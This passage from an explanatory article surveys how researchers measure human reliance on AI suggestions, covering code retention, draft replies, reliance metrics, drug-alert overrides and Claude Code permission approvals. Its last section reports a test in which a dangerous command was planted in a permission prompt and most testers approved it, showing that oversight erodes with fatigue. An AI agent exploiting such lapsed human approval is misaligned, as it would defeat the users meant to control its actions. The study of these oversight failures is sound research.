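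But a revert happens only when someone notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change instead of patching it. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6 and new features by 2.1, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that their data could miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

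### How long merged code lasts

People can remove code line by line without ever reverting the change that added it. Researchers have reached conflicting results on how long agents' code lasts after merging. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested whether the conflict came from the code or from the methods. They followed 854,139 lines, added by people and agents to 215 projects, for at least five months and analysed them in 88 ways.

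The team's main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how likely lines of code written by agents and by humans are to be modified at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means that the agents' lines last longer. For agents that work under a programmer's supervision, mostly Copilot, nearly all the analyses pointed to longer survival, and the main analysis in the team's earlier study gave a ratio of 0.76.

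For Devin, an agent that works on whole tasks by itself, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects showed that Devin's lines were modified sooner than human-written lines. Only three did when the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. Treating those lines as independent is the same mistake as treating 1,000 suggestions to 50 users as 1,000 separate opinions. When the researchers compared code within the same project, they found no difference between Devin's code and human code.

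The results also depend on which files are counted. Programmers often copy other people's code into a project and later replace the whole copy with a newer version, which modifies every line at once. About a third of the human lines were in copied or automatically generated files, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. Including these files raised the share of human lines that were later modified from 30% to 50%, while the agents' share stayed at 23%. This could have misled an analyst into concluding that agents write code that lasts far longer. A modified line also isn't necessarily a bad one, since people change good code to add features.

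### Draft replies to patients

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and clinicians can edit and send these drafts or ignore them. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of a hospital that works in a language other than English, clinicians used the draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. Among the 43% of physicians who used more than a tenth of the draft, the final reply contained 86% of the draft's words. The 86% figure leaves out people who deleted almost everything, so it overstates how much text clinicians kept overall. Word counts can also miss the edits that matter most, since adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the count but reverses the advice.

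Physicians who kept much of the draft spent less time writing, but clinicians spent longer reading before they acted, and their total time in the inbox was about the same.

Use has been lower at other hospitals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live trials seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened, so the gap between perceived and measured benefit found among programmers also occurs in other groups.

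How much people edit also varies widely from person to person. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, but individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The software's vendor supplied the figure for only 960 of 7,545 notes, so even the median is uncertain. A doctor who changes 2% may have been given excellent notes, or she may hardly be reading them. Edit counts can't distinguish the two, which is one reason researchers sometimes plant errors in drafts to see who catches them.

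### Wrong text that stays and useful text that goes

Problems introduced by AI-written code can remain in a project for months. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) that carried an explicit sign of AI authorship. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit to find the problems it had introduced, then looked for the same problems in the latest version of each project. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 22.7% were still there. The survival rate varied little with age, at 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old.

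Of all the problems the checkers found, 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't usually break it. About 6% were errors that could make a program fail. In one case, Devin used a variable that did not exist, which would crash the program whenever that line ran. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it, so a ten-minute retention check would have counted the line as a success.

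The study has no human code for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI code is worse than human code. Only about 9% of the AI commits introduced any detectable problem. The checkers also make mistakes. Two of the researchers inspected a sample of the reported problems by hand and judged about 86% of them to be real. Some of the 77% of problems that disappeared may have done so because a programmer rewrote or deleted the code for another reason, without intending to fix them.

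Deleted text is just as hard to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues collected public comments from Copilot users, including one who wanted a function that used Horner's method, an efficient way to evaluate a polynomial. Copilot wrote an ordinary version. The user deleted it, typed a function name that mentioned Horner, and got the right method with one small error. Another user pasted an error message into a file as a comment, and Copilot replied with imperfect advice that still led to a solution. Users wouldn't keep such advice in the finished program, so a retention log would record it as a failure.

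## Combining acceptance with correctness

To tell whether users judged suggestions well, an analyst needs to know which suggestions were right, as well as which ones users accepted and kept. Correctness is often hard to determine in a live product, but researchers can run experiments on cases whose answers they already know.

### Four outcomes

Suppose Ana and Ben each check the same 100 insurance claims and decide whether to pay or refuse each one. A model suggests an answer every time. It is right on 80 claims and wrong on 20, and Ana and Ben each accept 80 of its suggestions. Each suggestion then has one of four outcomes:

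| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Correct acceptance (Ana 72, Ben 64) | Over-reliance (Ana 8, Ben 16) |
| Rejected | Under-reliance (Ana 8, Ben 16) | Correct rejection (Ana 12, Ben 4) |

Two rates summarise the mistakes:

over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

under-reliance rate = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

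Ana's over-reliance rate is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%, and Ben's is 80%. Their under-reliance rates are 10% and 20%. As with acceptance rates, the result depends on the denominator. Dividing the 8 wrong suggestions Ana accepted by her 80 acceptances gives 10%, which is how often a suggestion she accepted was wrong, not how good she is at catching wrong ones.

A claim has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong suggestion ends up with the right one. This gives a simple formula for how often the person's final decision is right:

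final accuracy = a × h + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the model's accuracy, h is the share of right suggestions that the person accepts, and r is the share of wrong suggestions that the person rejects. Ana's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%. Ben's is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A dashboard would show 80% acceptance for both, even though Ana is more accurate than the model and Ben would do much better by accepting everything.

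With this model, a person who accepts 80% of suggestions could be right on anywhere from 60% to 100% of claims, a wider range than Ana and Ben show. Someone who accepted exactly the 80 right suggestions would be right on all 100 claims. Someone who accepted all 20 wrong suggestions and 60 of the right ones would be right on only 60. Each time a person accepts a wrong suggestion in place of a right one, they make two more mistakes, one by accepting and one by rejecting.

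*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out this range for any acceptance rate and any model that is right more than half the time. The range narrows as acceptance approaches 100%. At 95% acceptance of the same model, accuracy must lie between 75% and 85%, because users reject too few suggestions to change it much. A user who accepts less than 60% of this model's suggestions cannot match its accuracy, however well they choose which ones to accept. For a model that is 90% accurate, that threshold is 80%.

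### When more acceptance looks like better judgement

Ben accepts 80% of right suggestions and 80% of wrong ones, so he has no ability to tell them apart. For anyone like him, the formula simplifies to:

expected accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × acceptance rate

If Ben accepted every suggestion, his accuracy would rise from 68% to 80%, although his judgement would be no better. A company that redesigned its software and saw users' accuracy go up could easily conclude that the users had learned to spot errors, when they had only stopped rejecting suggestions.

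Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two redesigns for a model that is 70% accurate. Users start out accepting half of the suggestions at random, and are right 50% of the time. Both redesigns raise users' accuracy to 60%. With the first, users accept only 30% of suggestions, all of them correct. With the second, they accept 90%, and the suggestions they reject are all correct. Reporting only users' accuracy would make the two look equally good.

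The same analysis works on published results. In a 2021 experiment by Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people accepted 86% of the suggestions from a model that was about 67% accurate, and their final decisions were 61.5% accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues work out all four outcomes from these three numbers. People accepted about 85% of the right suggestions and 87% of the wrong ones, so their choices were slightly worse than random.

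In a small test, a person can beat the model by luck. If the model is right on seven cases out of ten and the person accepts seven of its suggestions at random, they have an 18% chance of beating it. Even with 100 cases, a person who accepts a random 95% of the suggestions from a 60% accurate model has about a 31% chance of beating it. A claim that people and a model do better together therefore needs many cases, and should come with the two error rates as well as the final accuracy.

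The formula also fails when there are more than two possible answers. A programmer who rejects a wrong line of code may write another wrong line herself. The second term then has to be multiplied by the share of correct rejections that lead to a right answer. With this extra unknown, the total acceptance rate and final accuracy are no longer enough to recover the four outcomes.

### What the person thought first

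Ana's 80 acceptances include many claims on which she would have given the same answer without the model. To separate these out, researchers also need the answer she gave before seeing the suggestion. The first answer, the suggestion and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, write them as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Ana's 100 claims might divide up like this:

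| Pattern | First answer | Suggestion | Final answer | Ana's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 12 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 12 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 60 |

Ana was right on 74 claims before she saw any suggestions and on 84 afterwards. In 66 of her 80 acceptances, she already had the same answer as the model. She switched to the model's answer in only the other 14, going from wrong to right 12 times and from right to wrong twice.

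Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, base two measures on the cases where the person and the model disagree:

relative AI reliance = 011 ÷ (011 + 010)

relative self-reliance = 101 ÷ (101 + 100)

Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's suggestion when they start with a wrong answer and the suggestion is right. Ana did so in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer when the suggestion is wrong. She did so in 12 of 14 cases, or 86%. Nobody is likely to score 100% on both, because some of a model's errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

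These measures make Ana look better than her over-reliance rate of 40% does. That rate counts eight wrong suggestions she accepted, but she had already made the same mistake on six of those claims. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it matters ethically whether a model led someone to abandon a right answer or merely failed to correct a wrong one. They exclude every case where the person's first answer matched the model's, because the answers don't show whether the person relied on the model or on themselves.

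This leaves out some effects. For example, a doctor who sees that a model agrees with her may skip a second look that would have revealed their shared mistake. The measures also use only some of the cases. Ana's relative self-reliance comes from only 14 of her 100 claims, so one more mistake would have lowered it by seven points.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, and paid them extra for every correct answer. They chose the reviews so that the model was right on half of them. Accepting more of this model's suggestions at random can't raise accuracy, so any improvement has to come from telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

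People who saw only the model's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. They therefore kept their first answer about 70% of the time when it was wrong and about 72% of the time when it was right, which looks more like reluctance to change answers than an ability to recognise wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72% as a sign of that ability.

Another group also saw which words had influenced the model. Their relative AI reliance was 39%, an increase that was only borderline significant. Their relative self-reliance was 69%, not significantly different from the other group's. They therefore kept right answers more often than wrong ones (69% versus 61%). Neither group became significantly more accurate than people had been on their own.

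Asking for a first answer can change what people do, perhaps because they become attached to a guess they have just written down. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues in which people identified everyday images. Those who had to answer before seeing the suggestion accepted fewer suggestions and gave less accurate final answers than those who saw it immediately. Since most products show the suggestion immediately, experiments that ask for a first answer may make users look more independent than they are in practice.

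### Recommended numbers

The weight of advice shows how far a person moved towards a recommended number, but not whether she was right to move that far. The shop manager who went from £100 to £115 after seeing a recommendation of £120 had a weight of 0.75. If the most profitable price later becomes known, putting it in place of her final price gives the weight she should have used:

best weight = (correct number − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

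If the best price was £118, the best weight was 0.9, so she should have moved further. If it was £105, the best weight was 0.25, so she relied on the software too much, and her error doubled from £5 to £10.

The weight of advice becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the recommendation. A manager who planned to charge £119, saw a recommendation of £120 and chose £122 gets a weight of 3. If the manager had already planned to charge £120, the weight would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Averages can also mislead, because a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group who all moved halfway to the recommendation or from one in which half adopted it and half ignored it.

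Researchers don't even write the formula the same way. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, gives a version that ignores the direction of the change. By that version, a manager who responds to the £120 recommendation by cutting her price from £100 to £85 also has a weight of 0.75, even though she moved away from the advice.

### Relying the wrong amount and choosing the wrong cases

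The measures above all judge a decision by how it turned out, which can be unfair. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of claim, and Ana follows it in a case where it is wrong. The table counts this as over-reliance, though her choice was sensible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds that the usual definition combines two problems. A person may follow the model too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about the right amount but in the wrong cases.

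They first define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the model. Ana disagreed with the model on 34 claims and switched to its answer on 14, so her reliance level is 41%. Agreements don't count because there is nothing to choose between.

Next, they compare the person with an ideal judge. This judge sees the same case, the same first answer and the same suggestion as Ana, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. The judge can still be wrong, because the information may not settle the matter. Suppose the scores are as follows:

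| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Someone who always follows the model | 80 |
| Ana | 84 |
| An ideal judge who must switch on exactly 14 of the 34 disagreements | 86 |
| An ideal judge who can switch as often as seems best | 90 |

The best anyone could do without looking at individual cases is 80, by always following the model. The most that careful judgement could add is therefore 10 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues express each kind of loss as a share of that possible gain:

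reliance loss = (90 − 86) ÷ (90 − 80) = 40%

discrimination loss = (86 − 84) ÷ (90 − 80) = 20%

Ana achieved the remaining 40% of the gain. She lost more by switching too rarely than by choosing the wrong claims to switch on, so she would benefit most from following the model more often.

This method also accounts for how serious each mistake is. If Ana and the model are about equally likely to be right about a claim, following the wrong one adds almost nothing to her loss, but the four-outcome table would count it as a full error.

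Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with a model's help. People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. Explaining the model's answers did not improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the model too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than the ideal judge would have. However, nearly all of the loss in performance came from misjudging which questions to follow the model on, so a general warning to trust it less would hardly have helped.

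Their reanalysis of Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment, which had found that explanations increased "trust", shows that the model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal judge gained almost nothing from the participants' answers. Every group would have done better by always accepting the model's suggestions. An experiment like that can't show much about whether people can correct a model, because there is so little to correct.

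The method's main weakness is that researchers have to estimate the ideal judge's score. If every case is different, they don't have enough data to know how likely the model is to be right on each kind. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the experiment's results as the truth, which gives the judge some of the benefit of hindsight. This probably inflates the discrimination loss, because it counts errors that nobody could have predicted as errors that a person should have caught. They report that a more cautious analysis, which groups similar cases, supports their conclusions.

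### Thirteen clinicians and 100 ears

A study from October 2026 shows how much can be learned from these measures using the counts that researchers usually publish. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues gave 13 clinicians at a hospital in Seoul 100 photographs of diseased ears. Their main task was to classify each as chronic otitis media (defined as a hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. The clinicians first did this on their own. Three months later, they saw the same images in a new order, with the model's diagnoses.

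This produced 1,300 pairs of answers. In 499 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the model's. After seeing the model's diagnosis, clinicians accepted it in 395 of these cases (79%), and 379 of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104 cases and were correct in 33 of them.

| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 379 | 16 |
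| Rejected | Not published | Not published |

The bottom row is missing because there were three possible answers. In 33 cases, the clinician rejected the suggestion and was correct, so the suggestion must have been wrong. In the other 71 rejections, the clinician was wrong, and the model's suggestion was either correct or wrong in a different way. The published counts don't separate these two possibilities.

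They do narrow down the answer. The model was right on 95 of the 100 images, so it made 5 × 13, or 65, wrong suggestions. Let s be the number of times a clinician's first diagnosis was wrong in the same way as the model's. The other 65 − s wrong suggestions differed from the clinician's first diagnosis. Clinicians accepted 16 of these, rejected 33 in favour of the correct diagnosis, and so rejected the remaining 16 − s in favour of another wrong one. The number of right suggestions they rejected is therefore 71 − (16 − s), or 55 + s.

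The study's other counts limit s. Clinicians' first diagnoses were right 833 times and agreed with the model's diagnosis 801 times, so in 32 + s cases the clinician was right and the model was wrong. Clinicians later changed 13 of those right diagnoses to wrong ones, leaving 19 + s right. Those 19 + s must be among the 33 correct diagnoses that followed a rejection, so s is at most 14. The rest of the 33 were errors that clinicians corrected without accepting the suggestion. Clinicians corrected 384 errors, 379 of them by accepting, so there were at most five such corrections and s is at least 9.

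Clinicians therefore rejected between 64 and 69 correct suggestions and between 35 and 40 wrong ones. Their relative AI reliance was about 85%, and their relative self-reliance was between 68% and 72%. They changed their minds much more readily than the people judging hotel reviews, and they had better reason to, because this model was nearly always right.

Users' accuracy rose from 64% without the model to 90% with it, but the model alone scored 95%, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. Most of the five-point gap came from correct suggestions that users rejected.

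The acceptance rate alone would not have shown which users were right more often when they rejected a suggestion. Senior residents accepted 84% of the suggestions they had initially disagreed with, and junior residents accepted 80%. But when they rejected a suggestion, the senior residents were right in 14 of 30 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for the junior residents. The three professors accepted 66% of the suggestions they had initially disagreed with, and were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected one. They were initially the most accurate group but finished less accurate than the senior residents.

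The three-month gap makes it harder to attribute every change to the model. In 33 cases, a clinician's first diagnosis was right and matched the model's, but her later one was wrong. The model can hardly have caused this, and Yi and colleagues attribute it to ordinary variation between one reading and the next. Some of the 379 corrections probably happened for the same reason, or because the clinicians had learned something in the meantime. The researchers excluded any image that two specialists had labelled differently, which made the images easier to agree on than those in a clinic.

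### Agreement and influence

Campagner and colleagues argue that researchers should measure influence, meaning how much a model's output changes people's decisions or their confidence in them. They analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies, on knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy videos. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis before they saw the model's. Their final diagnoses agreed with the model's 79% of the time, but they had changed their minds in only 8% of cases.

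Their influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between the clinicians' final diagnoses and the model's, minus the same figure for their first diagnoses. A value of zero means the model made no difference to how often they agreed. The index was 0.14 overall, but it varied a lot between studies with similar agreement rates. Clinicians agreed with the model 71% of the time in the knee study and 72% in the spine study, but the index was zero for knees and 0.27 for spines. The radiologists looking at knees mostly agreed with the model because they had already reached the same diagnosis. The spine result is less certain because it comes from seven orthopaedists who each looked at 12 images.

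The influence index doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. For that, Campagner and colleagues count the share of cases in which a person relied on the model appropriately. They include people who switched to a right suggestion or ended up right despite a wrong one. They also include people who became more confident when they and the model were both right, or less confident when both were wrong. They then compare this share with the share they would expect if the person's decisions had nothing to do with the model's:

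appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − observed share) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

The result was −0.05 overall, slightly worse than chance, and −0.59 for knee scans. The way the formula treats confidence may explain part of these low scores. A radiologist who makes the right diagnosis with complete confidence, and then sees that the model agrees, can't become any more confident, and the formula counts this as a failure to rely on the model appropriately. Good clinicians working on cases they find easy could therefore score badly.

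Clinicians who started with a wrong diagnosis were about twice as likely to keep it as to switch to the model's right one. Those who started with a right one were much more likely to keep it than to switch to a wrong suggestion. Cabitza and colleagues also found, in six sets of results that largely overlap with these, that clinicians made more errors by ignoring right advice than by following wrong advice. When the model contradicted them, they changed their diagnosis to match it only 28% of the time.

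The two papers use the same formula for the share of appropriate reliance, but Campagner and colleagues report 51% overall and Cabitza and colleagues report 28%. For the heart traces alone, which the same 21 people read, the figures are 52% and 17%. One possible reason is that the heart study doesn't seem to have recorded confidence, so its result would depend on how the researchers counted cases where the clinician and the model were both right from the start. Either way, readers can't assume that two such percentages are comparable because they have the same name.

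### No agreed measure

This problem is common across the field. Raees and Papangelis found that the 22 studies in their April 2026 review used many different measures, often several at once:

| Measure | Studies using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement with the model | 8 |
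| Switching to the model's answer | 8 |
| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | 5 |

Agreement and switching don't measure correctness, and final accuracy doesn't show how a person reached the right answer. Under-reliance was the more common mistake among the clinicians, but fewer studies measured it than over-reliance, so the research could easily miss it.

The names also conflict. Raees and Papangelis identify three traditions that use different terms for a person switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

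Researchers also disagree on how much acceptance is too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests from earlier work. Reliance may count as excessive if people accept suggestions more often than the model is right, if they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, or if they switch from a right answer to a wrong suggestion more often than from a wrong answer to a right suggestion. Suppose a model gives Ben 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and he accepts 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. He passes the first two tests even though he accepts 16 of the 20 wrong suggestions.

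Nearly all of these measures assume that every suggestion is either right or wrong and that people either accept or reject it. Raees and Papangelis point out that the text and code produced by generative models often have no single right answer. A draft email may be accurate but rude, and a function may work but run slowly. Researchers have done little to measure appropriate reliance on suggestions like these, which people can accept in part, edit and reuse.

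## Checking accepted and rejected suggestions in a live product

The clinicians in Seoul looked at photographs that specialists had already diagnosed, so the researchers could mark every answer. A hospital's prescribing software records that a doctor dismissed a warning, but not whether she was right to. To find out, the hospital can ask experts to review a sample of decisions, plant suggestions it knows are wrong, or wait to see what happens to the patients. Experts are expensive and disagree about standards. Planting errors deceives users, and the errors may not resemble the model's real mistakes. Patient outcomes take time to appear, and the hospital can observe them only for the option that was chosen.

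### Expert review of drug alerts

Researchers have used expert review most on drug alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Fifteen of the studies also report how many of those overrides reviewers, usually pharmacists, considered appropriate. The answers run from 29.4% to 100%, and they vary widely even within one type of alert:

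| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers considered appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

These ranges are approximate because they don't quite match the review's own study-by-study list, where the highest figure for interactions is 84% and the lowest for kidney function is 12%.

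Reviewers usually work from written criteria based on guidelines. If a doctor overrides a dose alert and gives the reason "will monitor", the reviewers check whether monitoring is an acceptable response and whether the patient's record supports it. Pairs of reviewers agreed closely, with kappa scores between 0.79 and 0.97 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). But two reviewers can consistently apply the same poor criteria. In two of the studies, both set in intensive care units during overlapping months of 2016, reviewers considered 82% of overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate in one and none in the other. Either the alerts or the standards for judging the overrides may have differed.

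Reviewers may also judge an override appropriate because of something the doctor promised to do but never did. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Over three years, the software generated 24,849 drug interaction alerts, and doctors accepted 40% of them. A doctor and a pharmacist reviewed a sample of 496 overrides and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate, based mainly on which drugs were involved. Some of the other 158 involved combinations that could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm.

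Slight and colleagues then read the patient records for the 338 overrides to see what the doctors had done next. In 121 cases the doctor had chosen "will monitor as recommended" from the menu, but only 43 of those patients had the monitoring. Doctors carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 cases. So 43% of the 496 overrides were both judged acceptable and followed through, compared with the 68.2% that people usually quote.

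The sample consisted of eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so neither percentage describes all the overrides at these practices. The other prescribers, more than 1,600 of them, may well have different habits.

Nobody reviewed the accepted alerts either, so the study fills in only the bottom row of the four-outcome table, where users reject a suggestion. A review of overrides misses cases where a doctor over-relies on the software by cancelling a good prescription because of a mistaken alert. Most research on drug alerts has this gap because it began as an attempt to explain why doctors ignore warnings.

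### How small the samples are

Expert review takes so much work that it may cover only a small fraction of cases. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two Saudi hospitals whose software produced 4.4 million alerts in about two and a half years. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides, about one in 14,000, and judged 79.5% of those appropriate.

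That average needs correcting because the pharmacists reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, even though some types were far more common. Duplicate-drug alerts made up 80% of all alerts but only 37 of the 307 cases reviewed. Alerts about a newly recorded allergy also supplied 37 cases, although doctors overrode only 718 of them in the whole period. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the estimate from 79.5% to about 87%.

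The weighted figure depends heavily on those 37 duplicate-drug cases, five of which the pharmacists considered inappropriate. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 28%. Across 3.4 million overrides, that would mean from about 200,000 to more than 900,000 inappropriate decisions.

The even sampling did reveal a problem that a simple random sample would have missed. Only 62% of overrides of drug allergy alerts were appropriate, and only 43% of those for new allergies. These alerts were rare, but ignoring one can expose a patient to anaphylactic shock. A hospital that wants to find dangerous overrides should therefore sample by severity, and reweight the results if it also wants an overall rate.

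The doctors' own explanations could not replace a review. They selected no reason for 38% of overrides, and 68% of the entries they typed were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

Alsaidan and colleagues also checked whether the software had followed its own rules in showing each alert, which many studies don't do. All 40 of the egg allergy alerts they reviewed were correct by that test, yet doctors had been right to override 38 of them. Many concerned vaccines for children. An alert can be accurate about the patient's record and still give poor advice, so analysts have to decide which they mean by "correct" before they start counting. Reviewers can avoid some of this problem by judging whole consultations instead of single alerts, as physicians did in an audit of clinics in Kenya, but that takes even longer.

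### Why a lower override rate need not mean safer care

Hospitals often treat a high override rate as a fault to fix, partly because of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings. Newer systems use machine learning to show fewer and more relevant alerts, but there is little evidence about how doctors respond to them. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, found that only 24% of 50 studies tested a system prospectively in use, and that 64% reported only technical measures such as accuracy.

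MedGuard, made by the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology, alerts the doctor when a prescribed drug matches nothing in the patient's record. It learned which drugs go with which diagnoses from 1.3 billion prescriptions. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined its use in a working hospital throughout 2023, when 44 doctors wrote 438,558 prescriptions. The system raised alerts on 2.28% of them, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Some of the researchers work for AESOP.

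An override rate of about 43% is much lower than 95%, but doctors accept a MedGuard alert by adding a diagnosis that would justify the drug to the patient's record. If a patient takes amlodipine for high blood pressure and the record doesn't list hypertension, the doctor can add the proposed diagnosis with one click. The record improves, but the treatment stays the same. In a two-year study of an earlier version, which did not propose diagnoses, doctors accepted 48.88% of alerts but changed the prescription in only 28.08% of those cases, or about 14% of all alerts.

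Accepting a suggestion can even make a patient's record less accurate. Rheumatologists often prescribe omeprazole alongside steroids to protect the stomach, and MedGuard tended to suggest that such patients had reflux or an ulcer. The rheumatologists accepted none of its alerts, which was probably the right response. A hurried doctor could have clicked "accept" to clear the screen and added a disease to the record that the patient didn't have. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the accepted diagnoses were correct or measure whether patients came to less harm.

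MedGuard's acceptance rate fell from 72% to 51% during the year. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors learned to enter the obvious diagnoses themselves, which left only the harder cases to trigger alerts. If so, the falling rate was a sign of success. But the number of doctors using MedGuard also grew from 17 to 44, and the departments that joined later included surgery, where doctors accepted no suggestions. This change in users could also explain some of the decline.

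A hospital can also lower its override rate by hiding alerts that matter. Suppose its software shows 1,000 alerts a month, of which 100 warn of a real danger. Doctors act on 80 of those and on 20 of the others, so they override 90%. The hospital then tightens the rules for showing alerts, and the software shows only 100 a month, of which 50 warn of a real danger. Doctors act on 45 of those and on five of the others. The override rate has fallen to 50%, but doctors now avoid 45 dangerous prescriptions a month instead of 80.

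Filtering also affects how to interpret an override. The Harvard-affiliated practices had already removed many trivial alerts. Their doctors overrode 60% of the rest, and reviewers objected to about a third of the overrides they sampled. The Saudi doctors overrode 95%, and the weighted estimate suggests that about 13% of those overrides were inappropriate. The two studies used different alerts and criteria, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect fewer overrides, and a larger share of them judged inappropriate, when a system stops showing warnings that everyone could safely ignore.

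### Planting a dangerous command

Expert review works poorly when nearly every suggestion is harmless, because a random sample will contain hardly any bad ones. Requests to approve an AI agent's actions are an example. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. If Anthropic counted both in the same way, the share that users rejected fell from 7% to 3%.

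A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless or that they have come to trust the agent. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than trust.

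Users do reject other requests, including 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. A plan is easier to read than a command and arrives less often, but rejecting one may also mean something milder, such as wanting the steps in another order. The rates for plans and commands show that users treat the two differently, but don't measure how many dangerous commands they would catch.

Anthropic tested that directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Each tester saw only one planted command, so nobody was counted more than once, and the margin of error is about two percentage points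 either way.

Testers who saw the command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Since nobody saw the command twice, this compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing. If slower or less experienced testers needed more prompts to finish their work, they would be over-represented in the late group. The drop is large, though, and boredom is an obvious explanation.

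There are better reasons to doubt that the 13.6% applies to ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Someone with three years of work on her laptop might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support a feature that replaces most of these prompts with an automatic check.

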